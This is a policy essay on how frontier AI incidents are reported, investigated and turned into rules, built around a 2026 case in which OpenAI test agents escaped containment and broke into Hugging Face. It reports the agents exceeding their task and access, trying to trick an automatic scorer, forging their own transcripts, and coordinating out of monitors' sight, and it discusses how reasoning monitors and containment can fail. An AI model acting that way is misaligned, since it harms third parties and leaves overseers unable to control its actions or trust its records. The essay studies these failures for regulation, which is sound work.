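Incident reports in California are exempt from public records requests. The state may share them with the legislature, the governor, federal authorities and other state agencies, but CalMatters (2025) reports that those copies may leave out what companies call trade secrets. Each year, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary that combines the reports. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first summary, and the federal one if the bill passes, would follow a year later.

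There are good reasons for some secrecy. A report may describe a weakness that other systems still have, and a company will write more candidly if its competitors can't read the report. The legislature also cited the risk that disclosure would compromise the response to an incident.

Anonymised totals suit fields with thousands of similar companies, but frontier AI has only a handful of developers. Even one line about agents that filled a dormant German wiki would reveal which developer was involved. If officials remove enough detail to hide the developer's identity, they may be left with "one incident involving loss of control", which teaches other developers nothing. It would be better to publish a short account of each incident after a fixed delay, perhaps 90 days, naming the developer and the kind of people affected but leaving out the method. Officials could extend the delay if the weakness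 had not yet been fixed.

The reporting form also needs improvement. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists what the form must include in Illinois, which matches the requirements in California and New York: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether the incident involved internal use. Developers don't have to state who was harmed or how they learned of the incident. OpenAI's voluntary reports include both. The federal bill would let the Under Secretary require more information by regulation, so officials could add these questions without new legislation.

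### Protecting people who report

Employees are the ones who notice incidents, and they may risk their careers by reporting them to a regulator. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a "covered employee" who tells the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send the person who reported a monthly update, and normally show the reports to directors and officers every quarter.

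Covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A network engineer who happens to notice agents posting on a foreign website probably isn't covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation, but the wiki case may not have been one. The narrow definition of an incident therefore limits employees' protection as well as companies' duty to report.

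New York's legislators removed whistleblower protection from the RAISE Act before passing it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The Illinois Senate Democrats say SB 315 includes whistleblower protection.

Whistleblower laws are written for employees who report somebody else's wrongdoing, but aviation also has a system for people who want to report their own mistakes. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976, collects voluntary reports of errors and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. Accidents go to investigators under separate rules. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details from the reports, put them in a public database, and alert whoever can fix a hazard. The FAA has NASA collect the reports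 because NASA can't fine a pilot or suspend a licence.

Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA doesn't use the reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still put the violation on record, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate as long as:

- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days;
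- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence;
- the FAA has found no other violation by the pilot in the previous five years.

A pilot who misread a chart and strayed into restricted airspace would normally qualify. One who flew there deliberately to take photographs would not.

The 2025 California report on frontier AI follows older fields such as aviation in proposing that a public body routinely collect reports of failures and learn from the pattern. SB 53 shares some features with the aviation system, including confidential reports, access for the public and anonymised publication. But it lacks that system's immunity, and its definitions exclude most of the near misses that make the aviation database useful. Reports can also reach the attorney general, who brings the lawsuits, so a cautious company will have its lawyers write them.

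Regulators should be careful in copying pilots' immunity for frontier developers, which are rich companies rather than individuals with a licence to lose. Immunity for any incident reported within 10 days would let a developer avoid penalties just by filing a form. It should therefore cover only inadvertent near misses that harmed nobody outside the company, and should not affect victims' claims. It should not cover repeated failures of the same kind. Individual employees could have broader protection, so that the company can't punish an engineer for admitting to having misconfigured a test environment.

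A separate body would have to receive these reports. A university or a standards agency with no power to fine anyone could do this if it forwarded serious cases. It could collect from every developer the kind of case that OpenAI now publishes voluntarily.

### What a count of incidents can show

A simple count of incident reports doesn't show whether AI is becoming safer, which people will want to know once an authority has a year of reports. OpenAI warned that its six reports don't show how often misalignment occurs, and the same will be true of California's annual summary.

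What counts as one incident is unclear. The wiki case could be counted as one incident, about 18,000 posts, or more than 3,700 accounts. When a model altered 27 summaries, OpenAI counted them as a single case. A sensible rule would treat events with the same cause as one incident and record separately how many people, organisations and model runs the incident involved. Without such a rule, a developer that counts each event separately will look far worse than one that groups them.

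Companies will fail to report some incidents, either because they don't know about them or because reporting them is against their interests. If outsiders find incidents independently, an authority can estimate how many are missing. Suppose a developer reports 40 incidents in a year and outside researchers find 20, including 8 that the developer also reported. The developer reported 40% of the incidents the researchers found. If it reported the same share of all incidents, there were about 100 in total (40 ÷ 0.4), and it left out about 60.

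That estimate assumes that the incidents one side finds easily are no easier than the rest for the other side to find. In practice, both sides easily find a noisy incident like the wiki, so the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Outsiders also can't find incidents that never leave the company's network. The calculation is still useful as a rough lower bound, and it gives regulators a reason to protect and pay for independent research.

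A broad definition creates the opposite problem of too many reports. If a developer's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day, and one in 100,000 involves some minor unauthorised action, the developer must file 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year. An official who reads 10 a day gets through 2,200 in a year of 220 working days, so the authority would need about 17 people to read one company's trivial reports, and a serious one could easily go unread among them. Companies might even prefer to report everything, since they could then say they had hidden nothing.

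Developers could report serious incidents individually within 72 hours and send the rest as monthly totals with a random sample of full records. An incident would count as serious if it affected an outsider, the model evaded monitoring, or staff had trouble stopping it. Officials could check the sample to see whether the developer was misclassifying serious incidents as minor.

Better detection also raises the number of reported incidents. Suppose a developer has 100 incidents in 2026 and detects 20% of them, then has 60 in 2027 and detects half. Its reports rise from 20 to 30 while the true number falls by 40%. A newspaper could accurately write that reported incidents rose by 50%, even though the company had become safer, and the company would learn that looking harder for incidents hurts its reputation.

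To separate the two effects, an authority needs to know how many tasks the agents carried out, what share of them the developer monitored, and how good the monitoring was. The developer can measure the quality of its monitoring by planting known examples of misbehaviour in its records. If the monitors catch 150 of 200 planted examples, they probably catch about 75% of real incidents that resemble them, so if they detect 30 such incidents, there were probably about 40 in total. Real incidents that don't resemble the planted ones will be harder to catch, and they may well be the most important.

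None of the three American texts set out in full above (California's, New York's and the federal bill) expressly requires these figures with an incident report. California's first summary will therefore be hard to interpret, especially if it reports very few incidents. Even if it reports none, another case like the German wiki could have happened, because the law probably didn't require OpenAI to report the German wiki case.

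## Turning an incident into a changed rule

An incident report helps prevent another incident only if someone preserves the records, establishes what happened, finds the cause, decides whether the cause is general, changes a requirement, and checks that the change works. In the United States, a developer can do most of this for its own models, but hardly anyone is required to.

| Step | Who can do it now | Who has to do it |
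|---|---|---|
| Preserve the records | The developer, and the victim for its own systems | A company that expects a lawsuit; otherwise nobody in particular |
| Establish what happened | The developer, the victim, researchers whom the developer invites, congressional committees, a state that sues | The developer, in a short report, if the incident meets the legal definition |
| Find the cause | The developer and its invited researchers | Nobody, unless the developer's own framework promises it |
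| Decide whether the cause is general | Anyone with detailed records from several companies, which outsiders rarely have | Nobody |
| Change the requirement | The developer for its framework, legislatures for the law | California's agencies, in part |
| Check that the change works | The developer and the auditors it hires | Nobody outside the company |

The California entry refers to SB 53, which requires state agencies to keep the law's requirements current, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

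The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 went through several of these steps, but SB 53 triggered none of them. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The public learned the details from the two companies and from researchers OpenAI had invited in.

### The warnings before the breach

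The agents were taking a hacking test in closed environments. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what its models could do. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that the company never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to the hacking test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service that supplied software to the test environments. OpenAI took the service offline, preserved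 its storage, cut off the agents' access and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a different flaw and were online again.

OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 19 July an alarm prompted OpenAI's staff to search their own network. They asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that it already had (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). On 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face. It told the public a day later.

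Neither company could have worked this out alone. Hugging Face had evidence of the intrusion but didn't know who was behind it, and OpenAI had the agents' records but didn't connect them to the intrusion. A duty to preserve records should therefore also cover the victim's evidence, perhaps with public money to help small victims. The duty should start at the first serious warning. If it had started only when OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers, that would have been a week after the attack ended and nearly two months after the first signs.

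By then some records were gone, and the investigators estimated that their files covered a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board. *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) describes the rest as logs that OpenAI failed to preserve. The investigators attributed the gap partly to test environments that reset themselves. The agents had also tried to falsify their own records, and at least 96 of the transcripts contained small successful forgeries. So a developer needs to store its logs where neither a reset nor a model can alter them.

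### What OpenAI let the investigators see

OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. Their findings appeared on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the same day as OpenAI's own report. Three people spent six days in total at OpenAI over three visits. They received more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning, and they talked at some length with nine researchers.

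They established that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart found each other on the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway.

The limits were also considerable. The investigators could not:

- put questions to the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the breach;
- search OpenAI's systems themselves, though they could ask for more data;
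- examine what happened before 26 June or after 13 July, including the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network;
- assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned fixes.

Three more questions were outside the agreed scope: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Rule-makers need all three answers because even a detailed description of the breach doesn't show whether it was a one-off.

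Because there was so much data, the investigators could read only a small part of it and had AI agents do most of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR didn't catch the model lying, but couldn't rule out that it had misled the investigators.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the scope and terms of the work. METR wrote that the report notes any removals that were important to its conclusions. But METR acknowledged that it relies on good relationships with developers and had worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. Those worries influenced its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. Investigators who depend on developers for future invitations have a reason to be lenient, even if nobody pays them for the work.

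Voluntary access had advantages. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected. When the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back and gave them nearly 1,200, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. A company fighting a court order might have taken months to hand over as much.

Kahn wants a regulator with the power to investigate and compel evidence. He cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who pointed out that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. A law could combine the two approaches by letting developers bring in researchers at once and giving a public investigator the right to examine whatever the developers left out.

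Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that a Senate subcommittee would investigate and sent it 16 questions (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). OpenAI was also asked in another letter whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see (Capitol Releases, 2026). OpenAI doesn't have to answer a letter, but a committee can follow it with a subpoena. California's lawsuit over the breach could also bring out documents, but its purpose is to decide whether OpenAI broke the law, a narrower question than how to prevent another breach.

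### Choosing which cause to regulate

Early accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had got by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't run the check they were worried about. A legislator who acted on the early accounts might have ordered developers to guard their answer keys, which would have done little about the main motive.

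OpenAI's account identifies several causes, and each suggests a different requirement.

| What contributed | Requirement it suggests | What the requirement would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The test environments shared a service that could reach the internet | A fault in one component must not be enough to let a model out | Agents that break through several barriers in turn |
| OpenAI's monitors of model reasoning weren't running on these tests | Monitor every run in which a highly capable model uses tools | Behaviour that the monitor misreads |
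| Staff let the test continue after the June alarm | Stop a run unless staff can quickly show that a severe alarm is false | Behaviour that raises no alarm |
| Agents kept working on tasks that seemed impossible | Reward models for stopping and reporting a broken task | Misbehaviour on ordinary tasks |
| Agents adopted goals from other agents | Test whether models reject instructions from agents without authority | An agent acting alone |

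The evidence for the fourth cause is specific. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. This cause would still be a poor basis for a law by itself, because developers often don't know in advance that a task is impossible.

The third looks most useful to a rule-maker. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An inspector could check this from a list of alerts and when staff responded. The rule also shifts the burden of proof to staff who want to continue, whereas in June the test continued by default. But it applies only to alerts the company rates most severe, and the June alarm might not have qualified. A legal version would need its own definition of severity, or a company could avoid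 pauses by giving its alerts lower ratings.

OpenAI's repair in early July was too specific. Staff blocked the route that the agents had used, and the agents found another within about a day of the restart. A law that named the faulty service would have the same weakness. A better rule would require that a fault in any one component can't give a model access to the internet, and would have testers deliberately disable components to check that the rest of the system still blocks access. OpenAI has adopted a similar aim for its research network. The company also warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

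Monitoring is harder to write into law. OpenAI's new policy is to monitor the chain of thought, the text that a model produces as it reasons, whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But it had used hindsight to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour, so the result is weak evidence of how the monitors would perform in the next incident.

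Kahn doubts that monitoring will work well, because Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood investigator, found that AI analysis of the agents' records often missed key details. This objection is weak, since noticing a problem is much easier than reconstructing several days of activity by 1,200 agents. Greenblatt's other concern is more serious. These agents reasoned and communicated in ordinary language, but future ones may not. A law requiring developers to read their models' reasoning could then become useless, while limits on what an agent can access would still help. Kahn compares such limits to the precautions companies take against rogue employees, since companies can't read their employees' thoughts either.

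A period without incidents after a new rule takes effect is weak evidence that the rule works. If a developer averages two serious escapes a year and they occur independently, there is about a 37% chance of none in the next six months even if the rule has no effect. That chance falls to 5% over about 18 months, but by then the developer would probably be using different models. Deliberately trying to defeat the safeguards can show much sooner whether the rule works.

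### One company's problem or everyone's

A legislator could also mistake a fault in one company's systems for a general one, but some of the evidence involves companies other than OpenAI. Kahn reports that Anthropic's models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests the same summer, and METR notes that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. Weak containment therefore seems common enough to justify a rule for every frontier developer.

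The evidence on communication between agents is narrower. OpenAI believes its agents learned to contact each other partly because it trains some models to work in teams. A developer that doesn't train models this way may not have the problem, or may have it for another reason, so a law requiring every developer to change its training would be premature.

Comparing cases can help separate two possible causes. Suppose agents escape from equally badly isolated networks at two companies, and the agents had impossible tasks at the first company but easy ones at the second. Poor isolation might explain both escapes, but impossible tasks can't. Two cases wouldn't prove the cause, but an official could use them to decide which requirement to consider first.

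Such comparisons need more detail than companies usually report. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue that existing reporting processes aren't sufficient for understanding incidents involving agents, and give users' prompts as an example of information that would help. Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt the company had given its agents, though METR described the instructions in general terms. A standard form for serious incidents could include fields for the instructions, the tools the agents had, the safeguards in force and the warnings that staff received. Companies could give sensitive parts to the investigator in confidence.

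### What changed after the breach

OpenAI first isolated the research model, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The company wrote in *Path to Astra* that it restarted the large run on 28 August. That was two days after it published its report, so outsiders had very little time to comment on the fixes.

Some of the later changes have a documented connection to the breach, while others simply came after it.

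| | Company practice | Proposed law | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source ties it to the breach | OpenAI's stronger isolation, wider monitoring and 30-minute rule | Notice to affected third parties; Representative Lieu's kill switch | None found |
| It came afterwards, for other or unstated reasons | OpenAI's alignment test before wider internal release of Astra; Anthropic's similar precautions | The reworked FRONTIER Act; the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which may draft bills; a bipartisan Senate bill | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 |

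A few of these could arguably go in either row. Lehane presents the alignment test, which a model must pass before more of OpenAI's staff can use it, as a measure for Astra, but the company had said in August that it was responding both to the breach and, separately, to Astra's capabilities. Anthropic made its changes after its own incidents. OpenAI proposed third-party notice in California, and the evidence connecting that proposal to the breach is second-hand. The commentator Goryachev writes that the company gave the breach as its reason for asking the state to strengthen SB 53. Lieu makes the connection explicitly, calling the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents a "case in point" in the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026).

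The dates alone are a misleading guide to what prompted these bills. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, but the bill is too long to have been written in two days. LaCasse reports that the people negotiating the Senate bill said their main motive was the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who feared human extinction. In California, SB 813 and AB 1405 dated from 2025, and OpenAI attributed its new support for some of the state's pending bills to a recent jump in capabilities.

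Governor Newsom signed those two bills in September. The final SB 813 sets 1 January 2028 as the date for a state agency to designate the independent verification organisations, and AB 1405's register of auditors is due by 1 January 2029. LaCasse says the organisations will assess new frontier models that companies release on the market. The research model behind most of the attack was never going to be released, so SB 813 might not have covered it even if the law had been in force.

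Third-party notice wouldn't have helped much either, because OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and the delay came before that. The FRONTIER Act might have helped more. If the June alarm had given OpenAI reason to believe it had lost control of its agents, its report would have been due by 30 June, 11 days before the main intrusion, though the report would have helped only if somebody had read it and acted. According to Lau and colleagues, the reworked version would expand incident reporting further.

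The House caucus comes closest to giving someone the job of finding the causes of incidents. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised by an attacker, caucus members intend to assess why and advise Congress. A caucus cannot demand documents, so they plan to rely on contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. Those contacts could help them brief Congress quickly, but the members would again depend on what the company chose to share.

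In September, members of the California, New York and Illinois legislatures also responded to the breach by asking the leading AI companies for a voluntary, industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). A pact could be ready sooner than a law, though a company could presumably leave it when it became inconvenient.

### How aviation separates investigation from rule-making

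The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and significant accidents in other forms of transport. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, as its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* explains. It can't impose those changes, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the aviation rules and decides whether to adopt the board's advice. This separation matters because an accident may expose a bad rule or careless enforcement, and an agency investigating its own work would have a reason to blame somebody else.

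Recipients accept most of the NTSB's safety recommendations. The board's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives an acceptance rate of 80.5% for 1988 and 82.2% for 2008. The figures change so little from year to year that they may be running totals, which would hide a bad year. According to the trade magazine ISHN, the board issued more than 14,900 recommendations in the 52 years to about 2019, and recipients acted favourably on over 80% of them on average.

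Acceptance is slow, however. The NTSB usually tracks a recommendation for several years before closing the file, according to its *Safety Recommendations*. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The board finished its investigation about a year later and made 50 recommendations. Six months after that, it complained that many of the serious safety gaps were no closer to being fixed, although it praised Congress for acting on some of them.

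The acceptance rate also counts every recommendation equally. A regulator could adopt eight cheap ones out of ten, reject the two expensive ones that would save the most lives, and score 80%. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* found that costs and competing priorities had delayed some critical aviation improvements for years. It also reports that a limited budget makes the NTSB work closely with the FAA on investigations, so even the NTSB's independence is limited.

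Still, the board has some features that frontier AI lacks. It can investigate without an invitation, and it must report to Congress every year on how recipients responded to its recommendations, according to Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019). Its chair must also review all open recommendations at least every five years and decide whether to update, close or reissue each one, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 49, §1116*. Five years is far too long for AI, but a yearly review would be practical with so few developers.

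The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have the same Under Secretary of Commerce write the rules and receive the incident reports. Congress could separate these jobs by creating a small investigation board with the right to see records, interview staff and have experiments run on the model under secure conditions. The board would publish its findings without needing the developer's approval, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The Under Secretary would have to answer each recommendation in writing by a fixed date. Unlike the FAA, a new AI regulator would have few detailed rules to amend at first, so some recommendations would have to go to Congress or the developers.

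A board would need its own money for computing as well as staff. METR and Redwood used about $400,000 of computing in their six days, and OpenAI provided it free. At that price, computing for a single investigation would take 4% of CAISI's annual budget of $10 million. A board that couldn't afford it would have to ask the company under investigation to provide it.

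## Deciding whether rules should be fixed or adaptable

An investigation board's recommendations matter only if someone can change the rules. The question of how easy it should be to change rules is much older than frontier AI.

The Collingridge dilemma comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can still steer it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

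*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. By the time people understood those harms, other technologies had come to depend on the car, so changing it meant changing them too.

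People can cite the difficulty of predicting a technology's effects early on as a reason to wait, and the difficulty of controlling it later as a reason to hurry. Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless and recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and fix it before it does much damage. For legislators, this supports making rules early, because control gets harder, and making them revisable, because early rules will be partly wrong. An inexpensive record-keeping duty is easy to correct, but a decision to let a developer publish a dangerous model's weights is very hard to correct.

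Croy objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and that Collingridge gives no way to decide how much to spend. Nobody in 1908 could have budgeted for monitoring air pollution without some idea that cars might cause it. Croy thinks most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. That describes frontier AI fairly well, because nobody knows exactly what the next model will do, but hacking and help with weapons are obvious risks to watch for.

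Liebert and Schmidt (2010) point out in *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience* that Collingridge also isn't very specific about what counts as "early" or "late". Frontier AI can be both at once, because businesses already depend on today's models while the abilities of the next models are unknown.

### The case for fixed rules

Companies can plan around a fixed rule. Suppose a law requires frontier developers to train models in a secure data centre that takes three years to build. If officials might drop the requirement next year, a cautious company will spend the money while a competitor holds off, betting that it won't have to.

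Courts also need a stable text to enforce. In *Adaptive Regulation*, the legal scholar Schrepel (2026) favours adaptable rules but accepts that a regulator who can change them at will threatens legal certainty and may enforce them arbitrarily. A stable text also lets the public compare a company's conduct with what the rules required.

I think the argument about pressure is the most important one for frontier AI. A safety limit matters most when it is about to stop a valuable product, which is also when people have the strongest reasons to change it. If a limit has an 80% chance of being kept each time this happens, it has about a 33% chance of being kept all five times if it happens five times.

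According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a fixed rule, a permanent ban on superintelligence, and Casar considers slowing its development insufficient.

But writing a rule as if it were permanent doesn't make it stable. If it can't work as written, somebody will probably change it anyway, perhaps in a hurry. The European Union postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems six days before the first were due to start, which didn't help companies that had planned around the original date.

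### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows what can happen to a commitment that a company is free to revise. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised stricter safeguards if a model reached certain levels of dangerous capability. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original text quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The pledge also covered deployment, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

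Version 3.0 dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- The capability thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either.
- Federal politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and government action on AI safety was slow.
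- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards that the highest levels required. A RAND report had called the strongest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would easily comply, but it said this would undermine the policy's intended spirit. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave TIME a blunter reason, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*.

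Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires a risk report every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic grades its own progress towards these goals but doesn't treat them as hard commitments.

The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some of them now consider every laboratory's safety commitments worthless. An Anthropic insider, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had specifically warned in the text that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The insider concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding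 ourselves to the mast".

Anthropic was free to change the policy, but people who had relied on the pledge still lost something. The timing makes the loss worse. Anthropic says it met the policy's third level of safeguards in May 2025 at reasonable cost, then rewrote the policy before reaching the levels that it might be unable to meet. It therefore dropped the pledge before the pledge was likely to force a pause.

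Anthropic's argument about competitors is still serious, because a pause by one developer may do little except put another in the lead. But it supports binding every developer and gives the public no reason to rely on voluntary pledges.

The rewrite also came in the same week as a deadline from the US defence secretary for Anthropic to allow unrestricted military use of its technology or risk losing a government contract. NDTV reports both events but does not show that one caused the other.

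Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down anyway. It delayed the start of its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) from November to January to improve security and alignment, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presents its voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The public therefore depended on the judgment of the company's leaders both when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and when it later paused without one.

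The new policy does make some changes easier to trace. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and target date of each goal that the company has completed or meaningfully changed. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards, and Anthropic reported completing it about three months early. The archive will test the company's candour better when Anthropic has to record a goal it abandoned.

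### The case for adaptable rules

A fixed rule can depend on an assumption that stops being true. The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act assumed that each AI system had a particular purpose, such as healthcare, education or policing. The purpose determined the level of risk, which determined the duties.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Its model could help with a diagnosis, write a story or produce code, so legislators could not classify it by a single purpose and had to add a separate chapter for general-purpose models.

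Schrepel argues that this repair succeeded only because the Act had not yet passed. That is probably too strong, since the EU later proposed and enacted its postponement of the high-risk duties in only about eight months. But many businesses wanted that postponement, and new duties for powerful companies would have been much harder to add. An Act passed in 2021 could well have gone years without suitable rules for general-purpose models.

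Tests and safeguards can also become outdated. A law written in 2023 might have let a developer skip safeguards if its model failed quick tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic's models now pass most of those tests, which leaves the company unsure how dangerous they are. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A requirement to monitor models' written reasoning would also become outdated if models stopped reasoning in readable language.

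Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends rules that would still be usable if AI progress slowed, continued at its current rate or accelerated. He suggests automatic "if-then" triggers based on capabilities or incidents, and a review every three or six months. His proposals are for public bodies that use AI. He bases them on a synthesis of other people's research, so he gives reasons for adapting rules but no evidence that adaptive rules work better.

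If-then triggers let a company know in advance how its duties will change with its models, but they help only if people can tell when a trigger has been reached and know what to do next. Anthropic's old policy used such triggers, and the company struggled to tell whether its models had passed some of the thresholds. It had also left the safeguards for later levels largely undefined.

### The case for few rules

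In his 2024 essay looking back on GPT-2, Jack Clark of Anthropic called policy "a ratchet". He argued that governments rarely give up power, so any power they receive today becomes the minimum they will have in future. He therefore preferred a few measures that would be useful in any future to an elaborate scheme designed for one predicted danger.

Clark was wary of licences for AI development, restrictions on large open-source models and new bureaucracies. He thought the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had discouraged the building of reactors, and cited it as a warning. But he wanted governments to monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

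His argument applies Collingridge's idea of entrenchment to the law. Once auditors earn fees from a rule and large companies have paid to comply with it, both may resist its repeal, especially if the rule keeps out smaller competitors. Regulators might then add to an "adaptable" set of rules but rarely remove anything from it.

AI rules can become looser. Colorado recently replaced its 2024 AI law with a lighter one, the EU delayed its high-risk duties, and the US government lifted its export restrictions on two Anthropic models within three weeks. But none of these governments gave up its power to regulate, so the cases support Clark's claim about power better than a claim that rules only accumulate.

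Anthropic's leadership now asks for the kind of power that worried Clark. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and that developers had to slow down so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation based on five principles:

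- Frontier developers would have to assess risks when they start training a new model or using it internally, as well as when they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models and audit developers.
- Outside evaluators would get access similar to an employee's.
- A much more capable model could not help to build its successors for an initial period of 60 to 90 days, except through safety work.
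- Authorities could block the training or deployment of models whose capabilities had outrun their safety.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the waiting period itself. The proposed legal minimum is more than four times as long.

Anthropic's position did change, but comparing Amodei's proposals with Clark's essay exaggerates the change, because Clark was giving his own opinion, not company policy. A better comparison is with the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October, which would have required the government to persuade a judge that a model posed an imminent risk from one of three listed causes. The November principles would let authorities following a clear procedure block a model that posed an "unacceptable" risk, which could cover far more. However, Amodei's essay is only an outline, and the actual bill could leave out much of that power.

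In both the February rewrite and the November proposals, Anthropic treats voluntary restraint by one company as inadequate, so the two are less contradictory than they look. This position is coherent, but it also lets the company keep its freedom until a law passes.

### Whether broad wording is enough

Some people think legislators can avoid revising rules altogether by writing them broadly. If a law requires developers to keep risk acceptable and names no technology, regulators and courts can apply it to new technologies as they appear.

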